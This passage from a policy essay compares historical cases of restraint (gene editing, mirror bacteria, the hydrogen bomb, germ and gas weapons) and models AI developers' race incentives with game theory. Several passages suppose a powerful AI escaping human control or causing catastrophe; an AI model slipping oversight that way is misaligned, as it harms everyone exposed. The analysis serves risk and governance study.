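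Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is still illegal in the United States and many other countries. Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which give some patients access to unapproved treatments, as a way round the federal prohibition, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. A company could also move to a country with looser laws. The Broad Institute, which licenses the newer and more precise editing tools, forbids its licensees to use them for heritable changes, and this private restriction is harder to avoid within the United States.

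### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of every such molecule. Nobody has made one, but biologists can already make some of the parts.

Mirror life recently attracted scientists and funders. Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia in February 2019 to think of exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation, and settled on mirror bacteria as a strong contender. The European Union, the United States and China have all funded work on mirror life, according to Ireland (2026) in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*. Also in 2019, the foundation Open Philanthropy began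 to fund research on biological dangers by Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Someone at the foundation had suggested looking into mirror life, Ornes reports.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about the risks of mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Creating them had been a long-term goal for some of the scientists, and most had at first doubted that they posed a major risk. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024) argues that immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might barely respond to mirror bacteria. Bacteria regularly leak into the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system normally clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they could multiply until they killed the host. Outside the body, the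 viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

They did not think safeguards would be enough. Researchers could design a mirror bacterium that needs an artificial nutrient, but it might evolve to survive without the nutrient, and someone else could fairly easily modify it to do so. The benefits were also limited. Mirror molecules may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but making them does not require mirror bacteria. The scientists therefore recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence of safety emerged, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. They also wanted steps to prevent anyone from making a full set of mirror genes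 or mirror proteins, and suggested considering a system to monitor purchases of short pieces of mirror DNA and their building blocks. They proposed no new restrictions on research into mirror molecules that did not aim to create a mirror bacterium, such as work on drugs.

Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, doubts the danger. He told Scientific American (*Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*) that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. Most food in nature has the wrong handedness for them. Adamala and colleagues reply that *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness and are common enough in nature, and that freedom from predators might make up for a poorer diet. Researchers cannot settle this by releasing a mirror bacterium, but they can study how immune systems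 respond to mirror proteins and how much suitable food soil and seawater contain.

Other sceptics consider the subject too remote. One expert who answered Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, did not take the threat seriously because nobody has come close to making mirror life. Most estimates put it at least a decade away. The timeline affects how urgent the problem is, but not how dangerous the organisms would be.

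Scientists have largely followed the recommendation. Several American funders have confirmed that they will not support attempts to create mirror life (*Danger in the mirror*, The Biologist). A group writing for Think Global Health says that, to its knowledge, all research with that goal has stopped. Participants at a US National Academies workshop in September 2025 still disagreed about the risk. One speaker suggested that research stop short of making a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, because it might lead to something that can copy itself (*Mirror Image Biology*, the National Academies' 2026 record of the workshop). The World Health Organization agreed in its *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) that the benefits look few and the harm could be catastrophic.

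Official bodies have so far produced more advice than binding rules. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, July 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, warned that some scientists might still try to create mirror life because they reject the warnings or think they can control the risk. A government might also want it as a weapon. The study recommends that the United States work with China on shared restraint and commit itself never to build mirror life, even if it suspects others are doing so. That advice makes sense if a mirror organism would endanger its maker as much as anyone else, because a country would then gain nothing by having one first.

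Mirror life is the example in this history that best supports the risk-reward explanation. The scientists stated their reasons in advance, some had wanted the technology, and they changed their minds after studying the danger. But they have given up little so far. Restraint will be harder to maintain if ordinary research on synthetic cells and mirror drugs makes a mirror bacterium easy to create.

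### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

The four fields differed in ways that help explain why some halts were easier to keep than others.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA | Human cloning | Heritable gene editing | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the field | Small | Small | Larger and growing | Very small |
| Stage when the halt began | First experiments | One cloned sheep | Early laboratory work | At least a decade from success |
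| Power to withhold money | Strong, through the NIH | Strong over public research, weak over private clinics | Weak over start-ups | Strong so far |
| Expected profit | Distant | Small | Small for disease, perhaps large for enhancement | Small |
| Who would suffer first | Laboratory staff | Mother and child | The child, then descendants | Potentially anyone |

Scientists kept to a purely voluntary halt when they would have shared the harm. The one proven breach came in gene editing, where He Jiankui stood to gain fame and the children bore the physical risk. In terms of the earlier rule, his share of the harm (*h*) was small and his reward (*r*) was large. The rule predicts this pattern, but four cases are too few to establish it.

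AI resembles a small field in that only a few organisations can assemble enough chips to train a frontier model, though many thousands of people do AI research. A halt in frontier AI would therefore require fewer parties to agree than Berg's proposed halt, because any well-equipped biochemist could have run the experiments he wanted to defer. But senior biologists could stop the work themselves because they ran their own laboratories, whereas most researchers at an AI company work on their employer's project. If they refuse, the company can give the job to someone else.

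Frontier AI is further along than mirror life. No mirror bacterium exists yet, so no one's sales or salary depend on one, while AI companies already sell their models and use them to build better ones. Supporters of a halt can answer that they only want to stop the next, more dangerous systems, which do not exist yet either. But a limit is easier to set in mirror biology, where biologists can name a specific part, such as the mirror ribosome, as the place to stop. Each AI model is usually just somewhat more capable than the last, so there is no such recognisable step. Gérard Escher, an adviser at the Geneva science-diplomacy foundation GESDA, argued for narrow red lines on mirror biology in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026).

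Shared norms are weaker in AI too. In 2017 AI researchers met at Asilomar, deliberately imitating Berg's conference there, and endorsed 23 principles, but they did not agree to defer any experiments. Some have since signed pledges or resigned in protest, while others think the danger is remote or that faster progress would save lives. A halt is still possible despite this disagreement, since many biologists objected to the 1974 letter and complied anyway. But the biologists were only asked to wait for one meeting, whereas AI researchers would have to give up the central aim of their field.

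Withholding grants would do little to restrain AI companies, which pay for their work from private investment and sales. But chips come from a small number of factories, so a government could deny them to a developer much as the NIH could deny a grant. A supplier could also forbid a dangerous use by contract, as the Broad Institute's licences do. Either way, the restraint would come from someone other than the researchers, and a chip maker would lose sales, whereas the NIH lost nothing when it refused a grant.

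The biggest difference between AI and these cases is profit. None of the four halts began when companies were earning large sums from the work, and the ban on heritable editing came under pressure once start-ups saw a market. The biologists could also keep most of the benefit without the danger by giving up mirror bacteria but not mirror drugs. Some AI systems with a narrow purpose, such as designing medicines, might likewise offer benefits without the danger, but developers of general-purpose models expect to earn the most from the same broad abilities that worry their critics.

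Shared risk may be the condition that AI meets best. If a powerful system escaped human control, its makers would be in as much danger as everyone else, just as the makers of mirror life would have been. But a biologist who abandoned mirror bacteria in 2024 knew that hardly anyone else was trying to make them, so the decision removed much of the risk. An AI developer that stops removes only the risk its own work adds to the risk its rivals already create. It may therefore fear AI as much as the biologists feared mirror life and still conclude that stopping alone would achieve very little.

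## Where does the explanation fail, and what can history prove?

The physicists who wanted the United States to give up the hydrogen bomb lost the argument. Unlike the biologists who gave up mirror bacteria, they had to consider a rival, the Soviet Union. The hydrogen bomb is the best-documented case of a technology that went ahead even though well-informed people judged the risk too great.

### The advisers who said no

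A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. In 1949 nobody knew how to build one. Whether to try became an urgent question on 23 September, when President Harry Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission ran the American nuclear programme, and Lewis Strauss, one of its five members, soon urged an intensive effort to build the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super. The commission consulted its scientific advisers, who met at the end of October under J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory.

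No member of the General Advisory Committee (1949) would endorse a high-priority programme to build the hydrogen bomb, although the committee gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of producing one within five years. It expected the weapon to be probably hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs. Designers could keep adding cheap deuterium, so only what an aircraft could carry limited the bomb's power. The committee foresaw no civilian use for it. Further theoretical study would be useful, but only a full test could show whether a design worked.

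The advisers accepted nuclear weapons in general, and in the same report they asked for more battlefield atomic weapons and suggested ways to produce more bomb material. But six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote in a majority annex that the hydrogen bomb's dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage" and that it should never be produced. They anticipated the objection that the Soviets might build one anyway, and replied that an American programme would not deter them from trying. If the Soviets ever used the weapon, they added, the large American stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return.

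In a separate annex, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed inviting other nations to pledge not to develop it. They thought such a pledge might work without inspectors because the United States could probably detect a test from a distance.

These annexes are the clearest risk-reward judgement in the record of restraint. The advisers wrote them before the decision, judged the weapon itself, and had influence. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that the government had almost always followed the committee on technical matters. Three of the five commissioners also opposed the bomb, as their chairman, David Lilienthal, told Truman in *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949). The commissioners added that hydrogen bombs might not let the United States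 destroy a much larger area by 1956 than additional atomic bombs would. Ships could deliver a hydrogen bomb of any size, which might leave the United States more exposed than the Soviet Union.

Oppenheimer later described the advice as less absolute. At his 1954 security hearing, he testified that the committee had told the commission its opposition could not be unqualified and permanent (reported in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*). He was defending his loyalty, so the 1949 text is better evidence of what the advisers thought.

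### "Can the Russians do it?"

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), the heads of the armed services, considered the same weapon and reached the opposite conclusion. On 23 November they wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the bomb if the United States did not, and that American restraint would not stop others from developing it. They also saw a reward, since the bomb might deter war and would give them more options if war came. They thought these considerations "decisively outweigh" the moral and social objections.

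Strauss made a similar case two days later in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949). He thought the danger lay in human behaviour rather than in the weapon, and he did not expect "a government of atheists" to give it up on moral grounds. He also corrected the commission's warning that about ten hydrogen bombs might dangerously pollute the atmosphere; later studies put the number at many hundreds.

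Truman asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson to advise him. Acheson spoke at length with the bomb's opponents. R. Gordon Arneson, who worked on atomic energy at the State Department, recalled in an oral history for the Truman Library that Acheson tried to see their side but was not persuaded. According to Bundy, Acheson could not understand why the Soviets would follow an American example, and neither Oppenheimer nor his fellow adviser James Conant gave a solid reason why they would.

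The three men gave Truman their recommendation on 31 January 1950 in a seven-minute meeting. Truman cut short Lilienthal's objections and did not read the supporting analysis. According to Arneson, who probably heard this from Acheson, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?", everyone nodded, and Truman said there was no choice. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman said that work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy.

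Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort in March. By then Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. His confession came too late to affect the January decision but influenced the March order, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025).

### Outweighed or unheard?

The advisers and the Joint Chiefs disagreed partly because they compared different things. The advisers mostly compared a world with hydrogen bombs to a world without them, while the Joint Chiefs compared a world in which both countries had the bomb to one in which only the Soviet Union did. The Joint Chiefs were concerned with marginal risk, the risk that an American bomb would add given what the Soviets were likely to do.

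A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose the United States suffers no harm if neither country has the bomb, a harm of *B* if both have it, and a harm of *M* if only the Soviet Union has it. Let *q* be the probability that the Soviets would build the bomb even if the Americans held back, and assume they would certainly build it if the Americans did. Holding back is then better for the United States when

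*q* × *M* < *B*

If *B* is 60, *M* is 100 and *q* is 1, the United States should build the hydrogen bomb, although it would be better off if nobody had one. The majority of the advisers in effect argued that *M* was lower. If American atomic bombs could deter the Soviets well enough to reduce *M* to 40, the United States should hold back even if the Soviets were certain to go ahead. Fermi and Rabi's pledge was a way to lower *q*, the chance of a Soviet hydrogen bomb. If it cut *q* to 0.5, with *M* still at 100, the expected harm from holding back would be 50, and restraint would again be better.

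So a president could share the advisers' horror of the bomb and still order it. Gordon Dean, a commissioner who would not renounce the bomb, came close to this position. He wanted to tell the Soviet government in secret that the United States did not wish to develop it, and to propose immediate talks on controlling weapons of mass destruction. If the talks failed, Dean and Strauss would proceed with the bomb, provided the Defense Department agreed.

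Acheson listened carefully to the judgement that the risk was too great and decided that other considerations outweighed it, whereas Truman hardly considered it. Bundy thought Truman was right to build the bomb rather than renounce it alone, but regretted that nobody offered him a third option, an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union not to test hydrogen bombs. Such an agreement would have needed no inspectors and would still have allowed theoretical work. Truman had received the core of this idea, because the commission's memorandum mentioned Fermi and Rabi's condition in a single sentence and attached the advisers' report. But no official asked the two physicists to explain it, and no one turned it into a proposal.

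Secrecy was one reason. George Kennan, the State Department's senior planner, never knew how many atomic bombs the United States had, so he could not judge whether they were enough. The advisers kept quiet about their report while supporters of the bomb lobbied the Pentagon and Congress. When newspapers began to discuss the subject in January, Truman hurried to decide before a public debate began. Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American science during the war, tried in 1952 to postpone the first test in order to seek an agreement, but by then Acheson would not try to change the plan.

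The case also shows that "enough of those who mattered" is vague. Before the decision, an observer would surely have said that the government's leading nuclear advisers and most of its Atomic Energy Commission mattered. The explanation holds if only Truman mattered, but then we are choosing who mattered after seeing who won.

### Was Truman right about the Soviets?

Truman's assumption was correct, although he had little evidence for it. The Soviet government had asked the physicist Igor Tamm to help study a hydrogen bomb in June 1948, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. But the United States had no information about the Soviet programme until the first Soviet test in August 1953, as the historian David Holloway notes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*. A similar assumption had been wrong during the Second World War, when the Americans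 built the atomic bomb because they feared a German one that was never close to completion.

American decisions also influenced Soviet ones. Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates* uses Russian archives to show that, within four days of Truman's announcement, a Soviet committee discussed how to speed up work on the hydrogen bomb. On 26 February the Soviet government ordered work on two designs, with a first test planned for 1952. According to an older *Research note* in *International Security*, Soviet writers did not mention Truman's decision as a stimulus. Holloway, who had access to the archives, concludes that the decision made the Soviet effort more urgent, as did later American tests. American restraint might therefore have slowed the Soviets, but it probably would not have stopped them.

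The physicist Herbert York later tested the claim that waiting would have been dangerous by comparing the two countries' tests. He concluded that the United States could have done nothing until the first Soviet hydrogen test and still developed an equivalent weapon in time. His conclusion supports the advisers' view of *M*. Bundy found the argument technically persuasive but thought no president could have survived the political damage if the Soviets had tested first. If Bundy was right, the reward to Truman was partly political, and he would have borne much more of that damage than the country.

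Soviet scientists could not easily have made a case like Oppenheimer's. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway said that they could decline to work on the bomb, but that opposing it in public was dangerous. Andrei Sakharov turned down the atomic project twice before joining Tamm's hydrogen bomb group. Such a refusal deprives a programme of one physicist but doesn't change the government's judgement of the risk.

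### Germ weapons after the treaty

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that when one side gives up a weapon, the other may keep developing it. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them in 1972. Soon afterwards the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that developed germs for military use, including strains that resisted antibiotics. At its height the wider programme employed tens of thousands of people.

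In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat and continued its biological weapons programme. Western governments learned the programme's true scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed the American renunciation. They assumed the Americans were hiding their programme better. The treaty had no inspections, so the United States could not prove otherwise, and the Soviets could cheat with little risk of exposure. Secrecy also kept the people of Sverdlovsk from judging a risk they bore.

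This counts against Conant and Oppenheimer's hope that an American example would influence the Soviets, but it supports their other argument. The Soviet Union had a near-monopoly on advanced germ weapons for almost two decades and gained no obvious advantage over the United States, which could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. That ability to retaliate made the American renunciation safe whether or not the Soviets kept their promise.

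### Poison gas in 1915

Germany, France and other states signed a declaration at The Hague in 1899 promising not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened thousands of cylinders and let the wind carry about 150 tons of chlorine into the Allied trenches. German officials argued that this was allowed because the declaration covered only projectiles, and cylinders were not projectiles.

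Some German commanders disliked the plan. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who led an army on the Western Front, warned that the Allies would copy gas if it worked, and that the prevailing wind would let them use it far more often than the Germans could. Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the general staff, went ahead because he wanted to break the deadlock in the trenches. Britain released its own chlorine at Loos five months later. By the end of the war, gas had killed about 90,000 soldiers, and neither side had gained a lasting advantage from it.

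Rupprecht's objection weighed risk against reward and was largely correct. It failed because the commander who made the decision expected an immediate gain and gave less weight to later retaliation. Chlorine was an ordinary industrial chemical, so it needed no long development programme during which critics could have organised. In the Second World War, the main European armies held large stocks of gas but did not use them against each other on the battlefield. By then, each side expected the other to retaliate at once.

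### What lists of restraint leave out

Grace and Maas collected cases of technologies that people had held back. One good case is enough to prove that restraint is possible. But such lists cannot show how often fear of a technology leads to restraint, because they omit technologies that people feared and built anyway. Social scientists call choosing cases this way selection on the outcome.

A list of technologies that people judged too dangerous and gave up can't show how often that judgement leads to restraint. If the list has 20 entries, people gave up 80% of the technologies they judged too dangerous if there were 25 in all, but only 10% if there were 200. Adding the hydrogen bomb and poison gas doesn't solve the problem, since they are chosen because they went ahead. Collections of failed prohibitions have a similar problem because they leave out the ones that worked.

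A better method is to start with everyone who faced a choice, whatever they decided. Bleek partly does this for nuclear weapons by counting every country that explored a programme. The data support the claim that most states that consider the bomb end up without it. But they cover only one technology and provide little evidence about whether fear was the cause.

Maas, in Verfassungsblog, describes a bias in the opposite direction. People remember terrible weapons and broken treaties but mostly forget abandoned projects. Later readers may also assume that an abandoned project would never have worked, and that the government would have pushed ahead if it had seen a real chance of success. They then count a decision to hold back as an engineering failure.

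The hydrogen bomb nearly became such a case. The physicist Hans Bethe wrote in 1952 that calculations made in 1950 had shown every important point of the original American programme to be wrong. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design only in the spring of 1951. The Soviets also spent years on a version of the original American idea before abandoning it as impossible. If both governments had stopped in January 1950, their archives would describe a bomb that could not explode. A historian might reasonably have classed it with the nuclear-powered aircraft and never counted the decision to stop as restraint.

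The two biases may not cancel out, because nobody knows the size of either and some abandoned technologies really were unworkable. Maas's examples also include restraint that had nothing to do with danger. Investors in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because many people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

### Does competition always win?

The political scientist Allan Dafoe offered a more general reason to expect feared technologies to spread. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), he argued that military and economic competition can push societies along a predictable path even if nobody chooses it. When some groups adopt a technology that makes them richer or stronger, the others must copy them or risk being conquered, bought out or left behind. Through this process, which resembles natural selection, most surviving groups eventually use the technology,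 whether or not anyone thinks it is good.

Japan seems to fit the explanation. Maas lists the Tokugawa government's restrictions on firearms, which lasted about 250 years. Japan faced few foreign threats for most of that time. After American warships arrived in 1853 and demanded access to its ports, the old government fell within fifteen years, and its successor built a modern army.

Dafoe thought competition explained most over long periods and across many societies, while individual choices and local politics explained more on a smaller scale. Two and a half centuries is a long time to forgo a weapon, and even a few decades' delay would satisfy many people who want to restrain a dangerous technology. Dafoe's mechanism is compatible with such a delay.

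Competition also has to be severe enough that those who abstain suffer for it. Sweden has done without nuclear weapons since 1968 and remains rich and independent, partly because other countries' weapons helped to protect it. Ukraine is possible evidence that states do suffer for restraint, because it gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory and Russia later invaded. The two cases suggest that how much a state suffers for abstaining depends heavily on its allies.

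Selection also favours only technologies that benefit their adopters, so it gives a country no reason to make mirror bacteria that would kill its own people. If a country wrongly expected such a technology to help it, competition would correct the mistake only after the harm was done, and a large enough disaster would leave no survivors to learn from it.

Like the risk-reward explanation, the theory becomes circular if its supporters assume that any technology people did not adopt must have offered too little advantage.

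### Comparing the cases

The table codes the main cases by what the decision-makers faced at the time. "Perceived risk" covers only harm that they and their advisers thought the technology itself could cause. "Outside pressure" includes pressure from allies, funders, voters and the law. The codes are rough, and a historian could dispute several.

| Case | Feasible? | Reward to the decider | Perceived risk | Rivalry | Outside pressure | Outcome |
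|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German poison gas, 1915 | Yes | High | Disputed | High | Weak | Used |
| American hydrogen bomb, 1950 | Probably | High | High among advisers | High | Weak | Built |
| Soviet germ weapons after 1972 | Yes | High | Unclear | High | Weak | Expanded |
| American germ weapons, 1969 | Yes | Low | Medium | High | Medium | Given up |
| Swedish atomic bomb, 1968 | Within years | Medium | Medium | Medium | Strong | Given up |
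| South Korean atomic bomb, 1976 | Not yet | High | Low | High | Strong | Key purchase cancelled |
| South African atomic bombs, 1989 | Already built | Low | Probably high | Low | Medium | Destroyed |
| German nuclear power, 2011 | Yes | Medium | High | Low | Strong | Closed by 2023 |
| Solar geoengineering | Probably | Low so far | High | Low | Strong | Held back so far |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes | Medium | Uncertain | Low | Weak | Halted for months |
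| Human cloning, 1997 | Doubtful | Low | High | Low | Strong | Held back so far |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Not yet | Low | High | Low | Medium | Held back so far |

In all three cases where the technology went ahead, rivalry was strong and the reward for whoever decided was high. South Korea faced the same conditions, but it stopped because its ally threatened to abandon it. Nobody in the table gave up a technology voluntarily under those conditions. Twelve cases chosen partly for their outcomes cannot establish a rule, but the simple model of the hydrogen bomb decision would predict this pattern.

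South Korea's government and the English investors who avoided sawmills both restrained a useful technology without judging it too dangerous. The strongest reading of the risk-reward explanation, that this never happens, is therefore false.

If risk means the total risk of the technology, judging that it outweighs the reward is also not enough to make states or firms give the technology up. Dean wanted a world without hydrogen bombs and was still prepared to build them. One could defend the claim by also counting the risk of going without the technology while a rival has it. But that judgement leads to racing as readily as to restraint, so the claim would no longer support a forecast that fear will hold a technology back.

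Fear of a technology contributes to restraint. It has had the most influence where decision-makers could do without the technology, where no rival was about to gain from it, or where someone else had the power to enforce a halt. Fear probably makes restraint more likely in general, but nobody has the complete list of feared technologies needed to measure by how much. Frontier AI promises a large reward to the companies and governments that decide about it, and each of them has rivals. In this record, fear alone has never been enough to produce restraint when both conditions held.

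## Why might rivals race even when each fears the outcome?

The model of the hydrogen bomb decision treated the Soviet choice as a probability that the Americans had to estimate. Two AI developers face a harder problem because both are deciding at the same time, and the best choice for one can depend on what the other does. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, shows how two developers who both fear a catastrophe can still race towards it.

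### Two developers and one prize

Suppose two developers, companies or states, each choose between racing to build a more powerful AI and holding back. If neither races, each gets 50, with no risk of catastrophe. If only one races, it gets a prize of 100 and the other gets nothing, but there is a 20% chance of catastrophe. If both race, each has an even chance of the prize, worth 50 on average, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 30%. If a catastrophe happens, neither gets the prize and each loses *L*, even if it held back.

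A developer that races alone has an 80% chance of getting 100 and a 20% chance of losing *L*, so racing alone is worth 80 − 0.2 × *L* on average. The same arithmetic gives the other entries in this table.

| What the developer does | If its rival holds back | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 50 | −0.2 × *L* |
| Races | 80 − 0.2 × *L* | 35 − 0.3 × *L* |

If the rival holds back, racing is better when 80 − 0.2 × *L* is more than 50, that is, when *L* is below 150. If the rival races, racing is better when 35 − 0.3 × *L* is more than −0.2 × *L*, that is, when *L* is below 350. The developer's best choice therefore changes twice as the catastrophe gets worse.

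| *L* | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 60 | −20 | 5 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 200 | 50 | 40 | −40 | −25 | Do what the rival does |
| 400 | 50 | 0 | −80 | −85 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

When *L* is 100, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 5, although each would get 50 if neither raced. A promise to hold back would not help, because each would gain by breaking it.

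Threats can sometimes enforce such a promise. If two sides face the same choice repeatedly, each can threaten to race for ever if the other cheats. But Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) point out in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that AGI would arrive only once and end the game. In their model, the threat works best while AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round, provided that both sides earn more in the meantime from steady development than from haste. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because less time remains to punish cheating.

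When *L* is 200, the developers are in an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. If both race, each can expect to lose 25, but neither will stop alone because it would then expect to lose 40. If both hold back, each gets 50, and neither will start a race alone because it would then get only 40. Both outcomes are therefore stable, and which one occurs depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

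When *L* is 200, a developer that is unsure what its rival will do should hold back only if it thinks the rival is more than 60% likely to do the same. At exactly 60%, holding back and racing are both worth 14 on average. The required confidence falls as fear of the catastrophe grows, from about 90% when *L* is 160 to about 14% when *L* is 300.

When *L* is above 350, rivals don't need to trust each other. Grace described this kind of case when she noted that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand, which takes no treaty because hardly anyone wants to eat it.

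A 2026 essay, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, uses a simpler model, in which a pause is worth nothing to either side, to find when a mutual pause is stable. Let *p* be the probability that a powerful AI causes doom, *D* the harm from doom and *W* the benefit of winning. Neither side wants to break a pause if *p* × *D* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the pause is stable when the chance of doom is above 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The harm from losing the race does not affect this result, because a side that trusts its rival to pause is not worried about losing.

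These ratios may not match how decision-makers see their own interests. A reader of the essay objected that a leader who expects powerful AI to cure ageing would value winning far more, because building it quickly could let them live almost for ever instead of dying.

The value of mutual restraint also matters. In the two-developer example, restraint gives each side 50, perhaps because both can keep selling the AI they already have. If it gave them nothing, each developer would prefer racing alone to mutual restraint until *L* reached 400, and there would be no assurance game. People who want developers to hold back can therefore change the game by making the catastrophe look worse or restraint more profitable.

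### The risk each developer adds

If the rival is already racing, the chance of catastrophe is 20% even if the developer stays out, and 30% if it joins. When *L* is 200, the extra 10 percentage points give the developer an expected loss of 20, but racing also gives it a share of the prize worth 35. A developer that considers only its own interests should therefore race.

If the developer held itself responsible for the full 30%, it would compare 0.3 × *L* with 35 and stop once *L* passed about 117. Because it weighs only the marginal risk, it doesn't stop until *L* passes 350, about three times as high.

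When both developers reason this way, they together create the full 30% risk. Each also ignores the harm it does to the other. When *L* is 200, a developer that joins the race improves its own position by 15, from −40 to −25, but worsens its rival's by 65, from 40 to −25. This is the problem of the decision-maker's share again, because the developer that decides bears only part of the harm.

The result depends on how much risk the second racer adds. If it added 20 points, as much as the first, both limits would be 150, and any developer who feared the catastrophe more than that would stop, whatever its rival did. If it added nothing, a developer whose rival was racing would race too, however bad the catastrophe. Abraham and colleagues assume the second racer adds nothing. In their model, one country's acceleration creates the full risk for both, so a country whose rival accelerates always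 does better by accelerating too. They acknowledge that the game would change if a second racer made a catastrophe more likely.

Which assumption is more realistic depends on how the catastrophe would happen. If any careless project could produce an AI that nobody can control, each new project adds a substantial risk of its own. If the first powerful AI would prevent all later ones, as *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* assumes, only the winner's mistakes matter, so a second racer adds risk mainly by making the winner hurry. According to the essay, if a loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe, holding back might become the best choice whatever the rival did.

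States can reason about marginal risk in the same way. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine that the United States is about to develop superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The American government sees a 10% chance of losing control of it in a way that threatens human survival. It also sees a 20% chance that, if the United States does not build superintelligence, China will, and will then either lose control of it or dominate the United States. The American government considers these two outcomes equally bad. A government that cares above all about its own survival would choose the 10% risk over the 20% one, even though its choice endangers all of humanity.

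This conclusion requires treating defeat as no better than extinction. Suppose the government considered defeat a quarter as bad as extinction, and China also had a 10% chance of losing control. Leaving superintelligence to China would then be as bad as a 6.5% chance of extinction (0.2 × 0.1 for loss of control, plus 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.25 for defeat), and the United States should hold back. The physicist Arthur Compton also considered extinction worse than defeat. When some feared that the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

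Other officials might disagree with Compton. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning that governments could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. The warning compares this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

### When the two sides see different dangers

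The analysis so far assumes that both developers agree about how bad a catastrophe would be. Real developers often disagree, which can cause a race that we wouldn't predict from how much either one fears a catastrophe. The table shows what happens when each developer acts on its own estimate of *L* and knows the other's.

| One developer's estimate of *L* | The other's estimate | What they do | Chance of catastrophe |
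|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | Both race | 30% |
| 100 | 400 | Only the less worried one races | 20% |
| 200 | 200 | Both race or both hold back | 30% or none |
| 200 | 400 | Both hold back | None |

A developer whose estimate is 200 would hold back if its rival's estimate were also 200. If the rival's estimate is 100, the developer knows the rival will race, so it races too, even though it expects to lose 25. Worrying this developer further may achieve nothing, because it would still race at an estimate of 300. Raising the rival's estimate from 100 to 200 would make it possible for both to hold back. A campaign to warn people about AI could therefore convince most of them and still fail because it did not reach the least worried developer.

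A very worried developer, with an estimate of 400, holds back even against a racing rival. This reduces the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 20% but gives the whole prize to the rival, who takes the danger less seriously. If the rival's estimate is 200, however, both can safely hold back, because the rival knows the very worried developer will never race.

All this assumes that each developer knows the other's estimate of *L*. If both put *L* at 200 but each wrongly thinks the other puts it at 100, both race. They might have held back if they had known each other's real estimates.

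Disagreement about probabilities has the same effect as disagreement about *L*. Suppose one developer agrees that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 200 but thinks it is half as likely as its rival does (10% if one races and 15% if both do). By its own estimates, racing is better whatever its rival does until *L* reaches 400. The more optimistic developer therefore faces a prisoner's dilemma, and its rival has to race too, even though it would prefer an assurance game.

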